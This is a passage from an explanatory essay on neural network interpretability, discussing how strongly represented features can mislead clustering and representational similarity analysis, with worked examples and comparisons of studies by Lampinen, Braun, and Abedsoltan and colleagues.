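Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Their transformers had an encoder, which processes the input text, and a decoder, which outputs the answers one after another. On strings of letters, simpler features explained more variance in the decoder's last layer, as did features that the network had to output earlier.

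On strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance in the decoder's last layer, while the maximum depth of nesting explained the most in the encoder's last layer. On simple English sentences, sentence structure was the strongest feature in the encoder. In the decoder, the choice of noun for a given role mattered more than whether that noun was singular or plural, probably because there are more than two nouns to choose from. Two analysts who cluster different layers of the same network could therefore correctly name different features.

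The image networks were trained to identify an object's colour, texture and shape, with ten possibilities for each. After the last convolutional stage, colour explained the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in residual networks, which have extra connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. Both types learned colour first and shape last, so learning order can't account for the result in residual networks.

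Residual networks do not always represent shape most strongly. When Lampinen and colleagues added two other objects to each picture and asked only yes-or-no questions about the first object, colour and texture explained more variance than shape. So the clusters can change with the task and the contents of the pictures, even if the type of network stays the same.

### Changing one answer at a time

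Variance explained measures association, so Lampinen and colleagues also changed the representations directly. They steered the network by adding or subtracting multiples of a feature's difference vector $d$ in the penultimate layer, then recalculated the answers.

Moving an input's representation along the easy feature's vector reversed the easy answer for every test input without changing any hard answer. Moving it along the hard feature's vector reversed every hard answer without changing any easy one, unless the move was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller move than reversing the easy one. Similarly, in the invented layer, an input at 3 on the first unit has to move by more than 3 to change sign, while an input at 1 on the second unit has to move by more than 1.

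This confirms that the outputs depend on both features. It also suggests that noise more easily disturbs a weakly represented feature. However, the experiment covers only the network's last step, where each output is essentially a weighted sum, and doesn't show how the earlier layers compute whether the sum of the four inputs is odd.

### Where the inference from clusters fails

An analyst who sees the two clusters might reason as follows:

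1. The clusters follow feature $A$.
2. The feature that explains the most variance is the most important to the network.
3. Therefore, the network mainly uses $A$.

The first statement is true, but the second is false here, at least if importance means a feature's role in producing the answers. Each feature determines one of the two outputs, and the network gets both right. The clusters are evidence that the network represents $A$ strongly, but not that it mainly represents $A$.

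Variance can affect what another model learns from the representations, as well as the size of the push needed to change an answer. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the penultimate layer to predict a new label to which the easy and hard features were equally relevant. The classifiers relied on the two features equally when both were weak predictors of the label, but much more on the easy one when both were strong predictors.

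In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues defend the word "bias" because the difference biases what researchers infer from the representations. They are sympathetic to the objection that "bias" is the wrong word for a difference with real causes and effects.

Interventions alone don't solve the problem either, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. Someone who started from the two clusters would test $A$, confirm that it changes an answer, and might never look for the sum of the other four inputs. A large change along one feature can also hide the contribution of another. The follow-up therefore recommends studying the network's behaviour as completely as possible. In this example, removing $A$ from the representation would leave all the hard answers correct, which would show that an explanation based only on $A$ was incomplete.

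### Comparing networks by their distances

The same difference in variance affects representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience for comparing two networks, or a network and a brain. Researchers compare distances instead of activations because the two systems' units may not correspond. They measure the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in each system, then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

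The follow-up compares a network trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The two-feature network looks very similar to those trained on only the easy feature and very different from those trained on only the hard one. Networks trained on only the hard feature don't look particularly similar even to one another.

The invented layer shows how this can happen. Take one input for each of the four combinations of easy and hard values. The distances between these inputs are:

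| Network | Inputs differ in the easy feature | Inputs differ in the hard feature | Inputs differ in both | Correlation with the first network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, at (±3, ±1) | 6 | 2 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Easy feature only, at (±3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Hard feature only, at (0, ±1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.44 |
| Both features, at (±1, ±3) | 2 | 6 | 6.3 | −0.38 |

With so few inputs, even two unrelated features have a correlation of −0.5, so −0.44 indicates almost no similarity. The network in the last row computes the same features as the one in the first, but RSA gives it a far lower similarity score than the network that computes only the easy feature.

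Linear networks can rearrange their hidden layer without changing the function they compute, which also makes RSA unreliable. Braun and colleagues changed the weights of such networks step by step in this way and tracked the RSA scores between pairs of networks. When the weights were otherwise unrestricted, the scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. When one network had the smallest possible weights and the other best resisted noise in its weights, the score was constant, but it was imperfect even if both computed the same function.

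Their formulas imply that, in a linear network with the smallest hidden activations and output weights, two independent, evenly split answers would explain equal shares of the variance. The gap between 50% and 5% must therefore come from something outside that theory, such as the difficulty of computing the hard feature.

For ReLU networks, Braun and colleagues give the example of adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. If its activations are large enough, this unit can dominate the distances between representations, and therefore the clusters, without changing the network's output. Braun and colleagues constructed this unit deliberately, whereas the two clusters that Lampinen and colleagues found appeared in ordinary training.

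These results also complicate comparisons between models and brains. Researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat that as the best score a model could reach. But as the follow-up points out, if two people compute the same hard feature with different patterns of activity, a model could reach that score without computing the feature.

Its most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple scheme, which supports only addition, hides each number by adding a secret random key and keeping only the last two digits. With keys 58 and 21, the numbers 3 and 4 become 61 and 25. A computer that doesn't know the keys can add these to get 86, and the owner subtracts 58 + 21 = 79 to get the correct answer, 7. Full schemes also support multiplication, which allows much more complicated calculations.

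Clustering the encrypted numbers would reveal nothing about the originals, even though the calculation is exact. The example shows that a system can compute with representations that nobody can read. It is weak evidence about trained networks because homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical limits may push networks towards simpler representations.

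### When clusters do reveal the computation

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) describes a more favourable case. The data consists of well-separated groups, each with its own rule for calculating the target from the inputs. For example, the target might be the sine of one combination of inputs in one group and a cubic function of a different combination in another. A network with one hidden layer learned to predict the target without being told which group each input belonged to.

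In a related experiment with 50 groups, about 22% of the active ReLU units had weights that closely matched the position and rule of a single group. With all groups equally common, nearly all of these units got more than half of their total squared activation from that group. Randomly oriented weights almost never matched a group this closely.

To test whether the trained network had found the groups, Abedsoltan and colleagues calculated how much each active hidden unit contributed to the output:

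$$p_j(x) = \frac{\lvert a_j\rvert\, \mathrm{relu}(w_j\cdot x + b_j)}{\sum_l \lvert a_l\rvert\, \mathrm{relu}(w_l\cdot x + b_l)} ,$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the unit's incoming weights and constant, and $a_j$ is its outgoing weight. They ran k-means on these contributions, with $k$ set to the true number of groups, and trained a separate predictor in each cluster. Each predictor used input directions taken from the weights of the units that contributed most to its cluster.

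For data with 2, 5, 10 and 50 groups, these separate predictors made smaller errors than a single predictor of the same type for all the data. With the stronger of the two predictor types, the errors were close to those of predictors given the true groups. The clusters therefore contained information useful for calculating the target.

The test doesn't show how much of this came from the clusters alone, because the predictors also used directions learned by the network. Abedsoltan and colleagues don't report a comparison with k-means on the raw inputs, which might have recovered some of the groups without a network. Their method also needs the correct number of groups, which an analyst of real data rarely knows.

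The two studies are compatible. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' data, an input's group determines which rule applies, so identifying the group is part of the calculation. In Lampinen and colleagues' data, the same two rules apply to every input, and the value of $A$ doesn't affect the hard answer.

The studies also cluster different quantities. Lampinen and colleagues use the activations themselves, whereas Abedsoltan and colleagues weight each activation by its effect on the output. With this weighting, a unit with no effect on the output contributes nothing, however large its activations. Doubling a unit's activations while halving its outgoing weight doesn't change its contribution. In the invented layer, the outgoing weights of 1 and 3 turn the activations (±3, ±1) into contributions of (±3, ±3), so the easy feature no longer dominates. The same might happen in the network of Lampinen and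 colleagues, which would be worth checking.

Training a separate predictor in each cluster is also a better test of what the clusters reveal than measuring how far apart they are. In Lampinen and colleagues' two clusters, the easy answer is the same for every input in a cluster, so each predictor could simply output a constant. The hard answer would still be 1 for half of each cluster, so the predictors would have to learn it from the four inputs as if there were no clusters.
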